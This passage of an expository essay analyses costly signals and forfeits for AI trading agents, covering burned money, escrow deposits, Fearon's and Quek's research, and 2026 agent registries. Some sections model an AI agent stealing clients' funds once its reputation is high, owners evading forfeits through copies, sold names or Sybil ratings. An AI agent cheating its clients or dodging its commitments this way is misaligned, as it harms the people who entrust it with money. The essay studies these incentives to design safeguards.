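A signal about type does not have this weakness. If A burns 96 in the contract dispute and B burns 96 in response, A still values the prize at 200 and still prefers a fight to backing down. B has learnt this from A's spending, and B's own spending cannot change it. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signaling one's type is often possible, while signaling one's future actions is at best problematic. Two trading agents that know each other's payoffs and are settling only whose terms to adopt would be signaling future actions, so each would have a reason to hold back its spending until the other had finished.

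Forward induction doesn't help the bound agent either. In the standards game, the two firms choose at the same moment, so a firm that expects X will choose X, and evidence of its expectation is also evidence of its choice. In the dispute, A chooses between fighting and backing down after B has challenged. Burning money shows that A expected B to yield, but an impostor expects that too. Once B challenges, the money is gone whether A fights or backs down, and an unbound, irresolute agent faces the same choice between 0 and −10 as before.

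### What happened when people could burn money

The argument about the two firms relies on strong assumptions about the players. Ben-Porath and Dekel themselves mention an objection by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, that people don't see burning money as relevant to the game.

Huck and Müller's *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages* (2005) mostly supports Rubinstein. When the experimenters presented the game as a table of payoffs, the player who could burn money gained no advantage from that option. When they presented it as a sequence of moves, that player tended to get their preferred outcome, but a similar advantage appeared when the first move was an empty choice between two identical games. Going first had made that player's wishes seem the natural ones to follow, and the threat of burning money had little to do with it. Players burned money in about 6% of cases.

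In *Shaping beliefs in experimental markets for expert services*, Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2013) gave experts the option to burn money when advising customers who could not easily judge the advice. Having the option did not raise the experts' earnings, whether or not they used it. Beck and colleagues were not surprised that customers read nothing into an expert's decision to keep the money, since that inference takes several layers of reasoning about the other person's reasoning. But they were puzzled that burning the money had no effect.

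People can learn to read the signal when it is simple enough. In a later experiment in Wrocław, 96 students played a game of the same kind with pictures of circles and squares instead of a table of payoffs, and practised it before the option to burn money was introduced. First movers burned money in 37.5% of the rounds. This made second movers more likely to give way and first movers more likely to get their preferred outcome. The effect was much weaker in a control group, where the first mover pressed one of two keys without knowing which would burn the money. Eye tracking of some second movers showed that they checked whether the first mover had burned anything in 62.5% of rounds when the choice was deliberate and 14.1% when it was blind. There was weaker evidence that the option to burn money helped first movers who did not use it.

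Brandts, Cabrales and Charness ran a related test in which an established firm could invest in extra capacity and a rival decided whether to enter the market. In one version, the established firm usually kept the market even though forward induction predicts that it has no advantage. Yet most participants' behaviour showed clear traces of forward induction, so it seems to be one of several influences on their choices.

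These experiments concern intentions, and everyone knows the payoffs. An experiment that Kai Quek reported in 2016 is closer to the contract dispute because the sender's level of resolve was hidden. Resolute senders burned more than irresolute ones, as the theory predicts, but the receivers ignored the signal.

That is especially bad for the resolute agent. If A burns 90 and B pays no attention, A gets 40 − 90 = −50, far worse than not signaling. Because B's belief is worth 128, burning 90 pays only if A is at least 70% sure that B will draw the right conclusion. An AI agent in B's place may know the theory better than a student volunteer, but the person it reports to may still make the final decision. It would help A to explain, when burning the money, why an impostor would not have done so, since the explanation costs nothing and B can check the arithmetic.

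### How much of the gain goes to waste

A resolute agent that burns 80 to secure a belief worth 128 has spent 62.5% of its gain. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, worked out this share for the standard signaling model, in which there is a continuous range of types and each spends just enough to put off the type immediately below. They define waste as what the sender spends on the signal, divided by what it would gain if it could prove its type for free. If rewards and costs change at steady percentage rates, the share is the same for every type:

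waste = β ÷ (β + σ)

Here β is the percentage by which the reward rises when the receiver believes the sender's type is 1% higher, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the sender's type is actually 1% higher. In the textbook case both are 1, and senders waste exactly half of the gain.

In the textbook case, a sender of type *t* gains *t* when the receiver identifies it correctly and pays 1/*t* for each unit of signal. At a stable outcome, passing for a slightly higher type must cost as much as it brings in. Passing for a type higher by a small amount *d* brings in *d*, so it must take *t* × *d* more units of signal. Adding up these increases from type zero gives a total signal of *t*²/2, which costs the sender *t*/2.

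Burning money costs every type the same, but this does not make σ zero or lead senders to waste everything, because a sender that values recognition twice as much is in the same position as one that pays half as much for the signal. Frankel and Kartik use this equivalence to fit an earlier model into their own.

The share of the gain that is wasted depends only on the gap between types and how steeply the reward rises, not on the stakes or the difficulty of the signal. If every sum in the contract dispute were twice as large, the impostor would gain 160, the resolute agent would gain 256, and 62.5% of the gain would still be wasted. A harder test makes every sender do less of it but spend more on each unit, so total spending stays the same. If β is 2 and σ is between 1 and 3, for example, the waste is between 40% and 67%.

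Competition makes the reward steeper. Frankel and Kartik consider a contest in which several agents signal and the one that seems best takes a single prize. If the types are spread evenly and σ is 1, *N* contenders waste (*N* − 1)/*N* of the gain. Two contenders waste half, ten waste 90%, and the share approaches 100% as the field grows. This could matter for markets full of AI agents, since entering another contender may cost almost nothing.

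Burning money leaves the resolute agent better off, with 88 instead of 40, but it does not always save resources for the two sides together. If B does not believe A, they always fight, which costs A 60 and B some amount of its own. If A burns 80 and B believes it, they fight only 20% of the time. A's expected spending then rises from 60 to 92, which is the burned 80 plus an average of 12 for fighting. Burning the money saves resources overall only if a fight costs B more than 40. If a fight costs B less than that, A has spent the money mainly to win the prize more often at B's expense.

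### Burned money and burned compute

AI has made mental effort an unreliable signal of commitment. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) points out that any costly resource can support an honest signal, and that mental effort was unusually stable because each person has one brain and technology cannot give them more attention. The cost of material goods, by contrast, changes with technology and capital. Burning a hundred dollars still costs a hundred dollars, however capable the agent that burns it.

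An AI agent might prefer to burn computing power, which it can buy without a bank account. B could set a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing to solve and almost none to check, as the Bitcoin network does. The solution would prove that someone did the work, but not how much they spent on it. Lachmann and colleagues observe that when the cost of a signal lies in producing it, natural selection favours senders that find cheaper ways to produce it, and the same pressure applies to anyone whose income depends on solving puzzles. An impostor with specialised chips might spend 10 to solve a puzzle that costs everyone else 90. Metered computing, which a cloud company sells at a posted price, is better evidence because the bill is in money. B should set its demand in money as well, since a fixed number of processor hours gets cheaper every year.

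A genuine bill may overstate the loss, because the cost that deters an impostor is the outlay less anything the impostor recovers. Suppose A shows B an invoice for 90 of computing, but the computation was a forecast that A needed anyway and would have paid 70 for. A has given up only 20, and any impostor would do the same. A may also recover some of the money in other ways. The cloud company might refund unused hours, or it might have the same owner as A and run the job on machines that would otherwise stand idle. A donation might go to a cause that A's client already supports.

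If B knows how much can be recovered, it can allow for it. When everyone recovers 60%, burning 80 requires spending 200, and a resolute agent would spend up to 320. Unequal recovery is a bigger problem. A resolute agent that recovers nothing will spend at most 128. An impostor that recovers more than 37.5% can match that and lose less than 80, so no sum will separate the two. By the cheapest-forgery rule, B should therefore prefer spending that is useless to every type of A, such as a puzzle with random inputs that B has chosen, or a payment to somebody with no connection to A.

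B can learn little about whether a costly signal works from how common it is. In the simulated populations of *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), some costly signals spread, and how far they spread depended more on their net return than on their cost. Agents that copy whatever has worked for others will settle on spending that returns more than it costs, which may be spending that is easy to recover.

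When an agent burns money can matter as much as how much it burns. Számadó and colleagues argue that exaggeration becomes worthwhile for a sender with little future left to protect. An agent whose budget expires on Friday, or whose operator will delete it when the negotiation ends, may have no other use for its money and lose nothing by burning it.

B should also ask whether A has burned the money for this dispute alone. An impostor with ten disputes could burn 90 once and show the same receipt to all ten opponents, at a cost of 9 per dispute. If all ten believed the receipt, the impostor would gain 800. A receipt that names the dispute and the opponent prevents this.

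The signal depends on what A loses, so A does not have to destroy the money. A could give 96 to a charity that neither side cares about, and somebody would benefit. A could even pay it to B, but then B would have a reason to claim that it was still not convinced and ask for more.

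## Forfeits that fall due only if the agent backs down

Burned money is gone whether or not A keeps its word, but A could instead arrange to lose money only if it backs down. Suppose A deposits 11 with an escrow company, a neutral third party that holds money for others. If B challenges and A backs down, the company gives the 11 to a charity. Otherwise A gets it back.

If challenged, an irresolute A now fights, because fighting is worth −10 and backing down would lose it the deposit of 11. The deposit has therefore made A's previously false claim "I will fight if challenged" true. If B sees the deposit and works this out, it yields 80% of the time, and A's expected payoff is 78. A also gets its 11 back, because it never backs down.

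A had to burn 80 to convince B, and burning money does not change A's later choice. A deposit that A forfeits by backing down does change it, so the deposit only has to exceed 10, the amount by which an irresolute A prefers backing down to fighting. Schelling's house buyer used the same method when he bet $5,000 that he would not pay more than his offer, since paying more would have gained him less than $4,000.

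### How large the deposit has to be

A deposit of 9 doesn't show that an agent will fight, because a challenged agent would rather back down and lose 9 than fight and lose 10. If B believed the deposit anyway, the bluffing agent would expect 78.2, slightly more than an agent that posted 11 and would fight.

B can't see how much A values the prize, so it can't be sure that a deposit of 11 is enough. Any deposit over 60 is enough, because a fight costs A at most 60, even if the prize is worth nothing to A. The equivalent figure for burned money was 96, and asking agents to burn too much turned away agents that would have fought. A deposit that is too large costs an honest agent nothing, because it gets the deposit back.

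Resolute and irresolute agents will both post the deposit, so B does not learn which type it faces. That usually makes a signal useless, but B only wanted to know whether A would fight, and both types will once they have posted the deposit. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats this as the difference between Fearon's two mechanisms, since sinking costs is a way of signaling and tying hands is a way of committing.

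The deposit does not deter an agent that will back down if challenged, whatever it loses, for example because it has no money for a court case. If B believes such an agent, the agent can still expect to gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68 with a deposit of 60. Deterring it takes a deposit of 400, five times the 80 that B could have asked it to burn, because the agent loses the deposit only in the 20% of cases where B challenges. If B yielded 95% of the time, the deposit would have to be 1,900.

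Posting a deposit, like burning money, can leave an honest agent with too little to fight with. The terms should therefore require the deposit to be returned as soon as A has committed its money to the fight.

### Cheaper threats and more fights

Fearon's 1997 model compares the two signals. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, and only the defender knows how much it values the thing. The defender chooses the size of its signal, and the challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. A challenged defender then fights or backs down. In one version of the game, the defender loses the amount of the signal as soon as it sends it. In the other, it loses that amount only if it backs down.

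Fearon found that defenders never bluff in either version: none of them sends the signal and then gives way when challenged. With forfeits, the reason is that a defender that means to fight can promise an enormous penalty for free, because it will never pay it. A forfeit small enough for a bluffer to risk therefore looks suspicious. (The result covers only equilibria that pass the "intuitive criterion", a standard test that rules out certain implausible beliefs about unexpected moves.)

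Fearon also finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. To see why, suppose that in the contract dispute half of all agents are resolute, and that B challenges 20% of the agents it believes, as before.

| | Resolute agent expects | Irresolute agent expects | Disputes that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, and B is sceptical | 40 | 0 | 50% |
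| Resolute agents burn 80 | 88 | 0 | 10% |
| All agents post a deposit of just over 60 | 168 | 78 | 20% |

Both types prefer posting deposits to burning money, and fights are twice as common with deposits. The additional fights all involve irresolute agents, which lose 10 in each and would have given way without a deposit. Since a deposit costs nothing unless A backs down, even an agent that values the prize at only 20 would expect to gain 6 by posting one. With burned money, B would have had to give way only to agents that value the prize at over 120.

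B can post a deposit too. If both sides bind themselves before either sees what the other has done, a fight is certain. An irresolute A that posts a deposit gets −10 if B has already bound itself to challenge and 78 if not, so it gains on average if the chance that B has done so is below about 89%. Two agents reasoning this way would often end up fighting. Fearon suggests that the appeal of tied hands may explain why many international crises look like contests in which each side tries to make its own retreat politically damaging.

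### When the signal also helps to win the fight

Governments can rarely send a signal that only sinks costs or only ties their hands. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilising troops does both. It sinks costs because the money is gone whatever happens. It ties hands because it raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. When Slantchev modelled both effects together, bluffing reappeared.

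In one of his examples, a state holds territory that it values at 0.6, and a rival values the same territory at between 0 and 1. Each side chooses how much to spend on its army, and the side that spends more is more likely to win. A war would cost the holder 0.2 and the rival 0.35, on top of their army spending. The holder does best to spend only 0.07 and hope that the rival isn't interested. A rival that values the territory at 0.33 or more then spends 0.33, and the holder gives up the territory without a fight.

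Some of these rivals, those that value the territory at between 0.33 and 0.42, are bluffing and would back down if the holder resisted. They are 9% of all possible rivals and 13% of those that mobilise. The holder knows this but still gives way, because resisting would carry an 87% chance of war against an army almost five times the size of its own. It could drive out every bluffer by spending about 0.28 at the start, but that is more than it would gain.

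Bluffers survive because a sincere rival has no reason to spend more than it takes to make the holder yield. If the rival could instead pledge a forfeit that was free unless it backed down, a sincere rival could raise the stakes until the bluffers dropped out. Bluffing works only when the rival is weak. If a war would cost the rival just 0.01, the holder expects trouble and spends 0.25, which makes bluffing too expensive. The chance of war is then 19%.

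In Slantchev's model, the holder gives way mainly because its own prospects have worsened. Scholars disagree about how far this explains real crises. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser contrast theories in which a show of force works by putting the sender's reputation at stake with theories in which it works by shifting the balance of power.

A company preparing for court is in a similar position. Suppose A spends 30 on expert witnesses, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80% and cuts B's to 20%. A fight is then worth 80 − 60 = 20 even to an irresolute agent, who becomes willing to fight. The preparation costs more than a deposit if B yields, but it pays off if B does not. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation that challenges Fearon's preference for tied hands, calls this a hedged bet against deterrence. For a resolute agent,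 the witnesses make each fight worth 60 more. If they don't change how often B challenges, they are better than a deposit whenever B challenges more than half the time.

### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later, which adds two kinds to Fearon's.

- A *sunk cost* comes first and is unrecoverable, such as the expense of building a nuclear base in an ally's country.
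- A *tied-hands cost* comes later, and only if the sender backs down. An example is the anger of voters when a leader abandons a public threat.
- An *installment cost* also comes later, but it is due whatever the sender does. The upkeep of the base is one, and Quek estimates it at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads.
- A *reducible cost* comes first, but the sender can offset it by carrying out the threat. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base in Cuba. That was a nuisance if peace held, and it would have made a war less costly.

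A promise to pay installment costs can be as doubtful as the threat it supports. If A promises to spend 10 a month for nine months, B has to ask what will make A keep paying. Quek notes that such a sender may need to tie its hands to make the future payments believable.

In the contract dispute, A could incur a reducible cost by paying part of its legal bill in advance. If an irresolute A prepays 11 of the 60, a fight will cost it another 49 for an even chance of a prize of 100. Fighting is then worth 1, so A will fight. The prepayment binds A as a deposit would, but A loses the 11 whenever B yields, so its expected payoff is 69.2, compared with 78 for the deposit. The prepayment has to be useless for anything except the fight, since an agent that can get a refund from its lawyers is free to back down again.

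In December 2017, Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults to test how people interpret the four kinds of cost. Each respondent read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). In the version with reducible costs, X would recover the whole cost if it carried out the threat.

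| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made the threat more believable than one with no cost in every case except installments, where the difference could be due to chance. A cost of 2 helped only when it was reducible. In the other three experiments, the threat with a cost of 2 scored slightly lower than the one with no cost, but these differences could also be due to chance.

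Fearon had already suggested why a small cost might not help. A sender that could have paid 10 but chose to pay 2 has shown that it wasn't willing to go further, which suggests weak resolve. The participants knew the scale, so they could see that 2 was small. A small cost also barely changes the sender's incentives. In the contract dispute, an irresolute agent that is challenged backs down whether it has already burned 2 or would forfeit 2 by doing so.

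That argument should apply to reducible costs as well, because the prospect of recovering 2 is no stronger a reason to fight than the threat of losing 2. Quek tentatively suggests that the participants found it natural for X to want its money back, however much it was. Psychologists have found that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain. If that is the reason, the effect may not carry over to an AI agent, which need not be influenced by money already spent.

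The table's rows are also hard to compare because the wording alone affected the ratings. A cost of zero is the same under all four descriptions, yet the ratings at zero range from 3.11 to 4.45, a bigger difference than a cost of 10 made in any experiment except the one on reducible costs. It is safer to conclude that large costs persuade than to rank the four kinds of cost.

Politicians seem to read such signals much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that sunk costs and tied hands both made a country look more resolved. How credible a leader found the signals depended more on that leader's outlook on foreign policy than on military or political experience.

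### Whether anyone collects the forfeit

A government can't easily put a forfeit in escrow to back its threat. The forfeit that political scientists have studied most is audience costs, the penalty a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. In an influential 1994 article, Fearon proposed that democracies can make believable threats because their voters can punish a leader who retreats.

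Survey experiments support part of this. Michael Tomz reported in 2007 that people disapproved of imaginary leaders who failed to carry out a threat, and that many of them mentioned the leader's inconsistency or lost credibility. Real voters hear about much more than the broken threat. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined international crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much.

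Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France issued an ultimatum, bombed Egyptian airfields, landed a small force, and withdrew within days under American pressure. In September, 49% of the British public had opposed an ultimatum and 34% had favoured one. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Eden's critics in the Labour party objected to the use of force, so they did not want to punish him for stopping.

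President Carter suffered politically for his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran, but Snyder and Borghard doubt that his unfulfilled threats were the reason. By January 1980, 58% of Americans had already told pollsters that he should have acted more forcefully, and he threatened military action that April. His rescue mission failed and voters thought him weak, but they might have thought so even if he had never made a threat. No pollster asked directly about the gap between his words and his actions, so the evidence cannot rule out that voters punished him somewhat for it.

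Leaders also avoid exposing themselves to punishment. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no threat that created a commitment the government did not already have. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences", which let them claim later that they had kept their word. Fearon acknowledged that leaders often make ambiguous threats and then back down, which does not fit the model. Leaders who back down can also cite new information, which dramatically reduced audience costs for the president in a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz.

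One objection to such evidence is that a forfeit that works is never paid. In the contract dispute, every agent that posts a deposit of 60 fights when challenged, so a researcher who counted lost deposits would find none and might conclude that deposits are harmless. Leaders who expect punishment may likewise avoid bluffing. Snyder and Borghard reply that some leaders back down, so researchers can see whether anyone punishes them. Their cases are few, but they suggest that voters do not enforce a forfeit reliably, because they decide afterwards whether to punish the leader and may be glad that the leader broke the promise. An escrow company with clear instructions has no such choice. For the same reason, a deposit that B's rival or A's own client could decide to return is worth much less than its face value.

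### Why states prefer to keep a way out

Alliances look like better evidence for tied hands. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether a nuclear state can protect a friendly country by announcing a commitment to defend it, which puts its own reputation at stake, or must also station nuclear weapons there, which is expensive. They found that formal alliances with nuclear states deterred attacks and that stationing the weapons abroad added nothing. This favours tying hands over sinking costs, although states may ally mainly with countries they would have defended anyway.

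In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that alliances do not really tie states' hands. In the introduction, Reiter reports that every alliance treaty signed since 1945 contains flexible language that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. Reiter also finds that no state has tried to make its threats believable by giving a computer the power to start a war, not even the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, popularly known as the "Dead Hand". States want to be able to avoid what Reiter calls "the wrong war" and would rather sink costs than lose that ability.

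Reiter's account contradicts Fearon's advice that leaders should generally prefer tying hands. Both agree that tied hands make fights more likely. Fearon's leaders accept that risk because, on average, they gain more from deterring challenges than they lose from the extra fights, while Reiter's refuse it because a nuclear war would be so much worse than any concession. In Reiter's account, states avoid some forfeits because those forfeits would work.

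Reiter limits the argument to commitments to go to war, and expects people to tie their hands more readily where flexibility matters less. In a contract dispute where fighting costs an irresolute agent 10 more than backing down, a forfeit is a reasonable bargain. It becomes a bad one if the cost of fighting can change after A has posted the deposit. Suppose new evidence raises the cost of the case from 60 to 300. An irresolute agent with a deposit of 60 backs down and forfeits it, but one with a deposit of 400 fights on and expects to lose 250, because backing down would lose 400.

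B would therefore do better to check A's funds and ask for a little over 60 than to demand 400 from everyone just to exclude agents that can't afford a fight. When Reiter's states do tie their hands, they go no further than they think the threat requires.

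## Checking that an AI agent cannot escape the forfeit

A deposit of 11 binds an irresolute agent only if the agent actually loses the 11 when it backs down. The agent might get the money back, pledge the same money to several opponents, or let the loss fall on a name or a version of itself that it no longer needs. People try these things too, but software makes most of them easier.

### Getting the money back

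As with burned money, A may be able to recover what it forfeits. The escrow company may have the same owner as A, or an insurer may have agreed to refund the loss. Suppose A expects to escape the forfeit nine times in ten. Backing down with a deposit of 11 then costs A 1.10 on average, so A would rather back down than lose 10 in a fight. To bind A, the deposit has to exceed 100. B should divide the deposit it would otherwise ask for by the chance that A will actually lose it. If B wanted 60 because it can't see how much A values the prize, it now needs 600.

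A bigger deposit helps only if A is unsure whether it will escape the forfeit. Suppose instead that nine agents in ten own their escrow company and the tenth does not. A deposit of 101 binds none of the nine, and a deposit of 11 would have been enough to bind the tenth. B is better off finding out who owns the escrow company than asking for a larger deposit.

A deposit may also be someone else's money. A surety, a firm that pledges its own funds on a customer's behalf, might post the 11 for A. If A backs down, the surety loses 11 and A loses nothing, unless the surety can recover the money from A or charge A more in future.

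### One deposit shown to twenty opponents

Suppose A has 20 disputes like the one with B and shows every opponent the same deposit of 11. Opponents who believe A challenge it 20% of the time, so A should expect four challenges. Fighting all four costs 40. Backing down from all four costs 11, because A can lose the deposit only once. A therefore backs down and expects 1,589 (16 prizes of 100, less the deposit). With a separate deposit of 11 for each opponent, A would have fought and expected 1,560.

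A deposit of 11 covers one challenge, but A will face two or more 93% of the time. Raising the deposit to 41 covers the average of four challenges, but there is a 37% chance of five or more.

Even a forfeit of 150 isn't quite safe. It easily covers the challenges that 20 trusting opponents would make. But if they all suspect that A has overstretched itself and challenge, fighting costs 200, so A gives up the 150 instead. The suspicion then proves correct, much as a rumour can bring down a bank by making everyone withdraw at once. A total forfeit of more than 200 removes the danger. It is better still if each breach forfeits 11 and leaves the rest in place for the other opponents.

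B can't check any of this unless it can see what else A has pledged. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes adding up the penalties on all of an agent's active contracts and capping the total at a level that depends on how well the agent does in robustness tests. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) would let an agent act under a new contract only if its locked bond covers everything already open plus the largest payout the new contract allows. Either rule needs a record that all the opponents can read. A private letter confirming that A has 11 on deposit would be accurate in all 20 disputes, but it wouldn't show any opponent that A had pledged the same 11 in the other 19.

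### Names that cost nothing to replace

An agent could stake its reputation instead of money. Suppose opponents believe any agent with a clean record. If the agent can get a new name for free, it can back down today and return tomorrow with a record as clean as the old one, so staking its reputation does not commit it to following through.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models a large number of players who meet at random, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names whenever they like. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players treat them badly until they have earned some standing. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this.

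In the contract dispute, opponents could impose dues by always challenging an agent in its first dispute under a name. An irresolute newcomer would have to fight to earn a record, for a payoff of −10, whereas an established agent expects 78. An established agent that backs down therefore saves 10 now but is 88 worse off in its next dispute, so it fights. Honest newcomers lose out under this arrangement, since a resolute one gets 40 from its first dispute instead of 168.

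Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways round this. Newcomers could pay an entry fee, which in the dispute would have to be more than 10 per name, but the fee shuts out people who have little to gain. Or an authority could give everyone a free name that they can't replace. They describe how to do this with standard encryption, so that a name need not reveal who holds it. For AI agents, the authority would have to give one name to each owner rather than to each agent, since an owner can make any number of agents.

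### When it pays to cash in a reputation

A costly new name doesn't settle the matter, because an agent may still decide that its reputation is worth less than what it can get by ruining it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent that handles other people's money. A better and longer record brings it more business. In each period the agent can serve its clients honestly for a fee, or steal part of what they have entrusted to it and start again with a poor record or a new name. It prefers to steal when

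(θ − s)*v* − *r* + *R* > *fv* − *k* + *H*

Here *v* is the amount of business the agent handles, θ is the share of it that the agent can steal, and *f* is its fee. The agent has locked up a stake equal to a share *s* of the business, which it will lose if it steals. Keeping the stake locked up costs *k* each period. The direct cost of starting again is *r*, and *R* is what the agent expects to earn after starting again. *H* is what it would earn in future under its old name, less the cost of good service.

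A better reputation raises *H*, the agent's reason to stay honest, but it also raises *v*, and so the amount the agent could steal. If reputations change slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β), where β is how much the agent values next period's income relative to this period's.

Gatta and colleagues run their model with a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70% and, in some runs, a β of 0.9. Suppose an agent can do at most 1,000 of business a period, a new name brings in 10, and starting again costs 50. In the simplest case, where an honest agent's business stays constant, a permanent 6% fee is worth 0.6 per unit of business.

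- An agent that handles 200 can earn 120 by staying honest. If it steals, it takes 140, pays 50 to start again, and has a new name worth about 5, which leaves it with 95. It stays honest.
- An agent that handles 800 can earn 480 by staying honest and 515 by stealing, so it steals. The turning point is at about 446.

Only the agent with the better reputation cheats. If starting again under a new name cost at least 106 instead of 50, no agent would cheat, however large its business. If it were free, every agent would cheat repeatedly, taking a new name each time.

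A stake helps for the same reason that a deposit does. If the agent that handles 800 has to stake 10% of its business, it loses 80 by stealing, which cuts its payoff from theft from 515 to 435. If locking up money costs 3% a period, honest work is worth 456 instead of 480, so the agent stays honest but earns 5% less. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never improves the quality of service and may lower it, because each extra client is worth less to the agent. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that the agent has little other use for.

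Nobody has yet tested this model on real agents, but its central point applies to the contract dispute. If a good reputation is worth 88 to A in the next dispute, A will go through with a fight that is 10 worse than backing down, but not one that is 250 worse, as when new evidence raised the cost of the case to 300.

### Copies and successors

Suppose agent A will lose its deposit if it accepts less than the full prize. A's owner can start a copy of A under another name and send it to settle with B for less. The copy has promised nothing and A itself has not settled, so A gets its deposit back. No deposit is large enough to prevent this, so the terms have to cover anyone who settles on the owner's behalf.

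An owner can also retrain an agent or replace it with a newer model, which makes a forfeit ineffective if it mattered only to the old version. A deposit of the client's own money still works after the change, because the client loses it whichever version backs down.

Baxi would register a hash of each agent's weights, a digital fingerprint of the numbers that determine its behaviour. Any change to the weights would void the agent's certificate until it passed its tests again, so that B does not rely on tests of a model that has since changed. But the change should not cancel the agent's debts, or an owner could escape any forfeit by altering a single weight.

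An agent may also be able to escape the forfeit by selling its name. Under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents that the next part describes, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the agent's record goes with it. A name that would sell for 30 is a useful forfeit because backing down would make it worthless, and A would save only 10. But once B has challenged A, A could sell the name for 30 and then back down, leaving the buyer with the loss. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, advises people to check for changes of ownership before they trust a record. B could also insist that nobody can transfer the name while the commitment is open.

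The surest protection against copies and successors is to make the owner bear the loss. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which every agent traces back to a responsible human, who receives its rewards and penalties. A related proposal, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), includes permanently revoking the owner's right to deploy new agents. This ban would also cover copies and successors of the agent that broke its word. However, the owner may be a shell company with almost no money, which would lose little by being banned, so B should look for an owner with other business to protect.

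### What agents can post in 2026

Most of the infrastructure for agents' forfeits is on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and programs on it can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a draft standard with three registries, which record agents' identities, ratings from their clients, and independent checks of their work. The first two have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026 and are now on more than twenty networks, according to Singh, whose company sells services to developers who use them. The registry for independent checks is not yet in official use. None of the three holds deposits, and the standard leaves the confiscation of stakes (slashing) to other systems, so an agent can lose only its name and record there.

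That forfeit is very small at present. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026, including 173,473 registered agents. On each network, at most 15% of agents had a valid file that even claimed a working service. An owner may not rate its own agent, but it can do so from a new account. One top rating was enough to lift the median agent above 90 out of 100, at a median cost of between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents. If the figures in the contract dispute were dollars, A would need to lose more than $10 by backing down, but it could repair its record for less than 10 cents.

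Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers on each network got their first funds from the same source as other reviewers. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, so these figures may overstate how many reviewers are Sybils. But at least 98.7% of the ratings on each network came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Singh's advice to count only ratings from known clients or with proof of payment is sensible, but it would exclude nearly all of these ratings. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much trust honest agents extend to a whole group, so that inventing new members does not raise the limit.

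Under ERC-8183, a draft standard that Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) published in February, a client pays for a job into escrow. The agent submits its work, and an evaluator either releases the payment or returns it to the client. The agent posts no deposit, so it can lose only its fee for the job, though developers can add rules that require one. The software package *erc8183 0.5.0* lists one contract on a main network, where transactions use real money. Two evaluator projects described in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* were still on test networks.

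Recourse, a scheme by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comes closest to a real forfeit. Before an agent acts, its operator locks up a bond under a contract that fixes what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage, and what the operator will pay. If the agent deletes too many records from a database, for example, the system first restores a saved copy, and the bond pays for whatever remains lost. The scheme doesn't cover leaked data or irreversible payments, and so far it runs only on a blockchain test network. In simulated database failures, it left about half as much harm uncompensated as permission checks and local repairs alone did. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well, so the blockchain matters only if the two sides can't agree on a company to trust with the money.

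*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a similar design. A provider registers a promise and deposits a reserve. A fingerprint of the agent's activity log goes on the blockchain, so nobody can change the log undetected before a verifier reads it.

Designers built these systems to handle broken promises to customers, not threats. For a threat like A's, the practical choice in 2026 is to deposit the client's own money with an established escrow company.

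### Who decides that a commitment was broken

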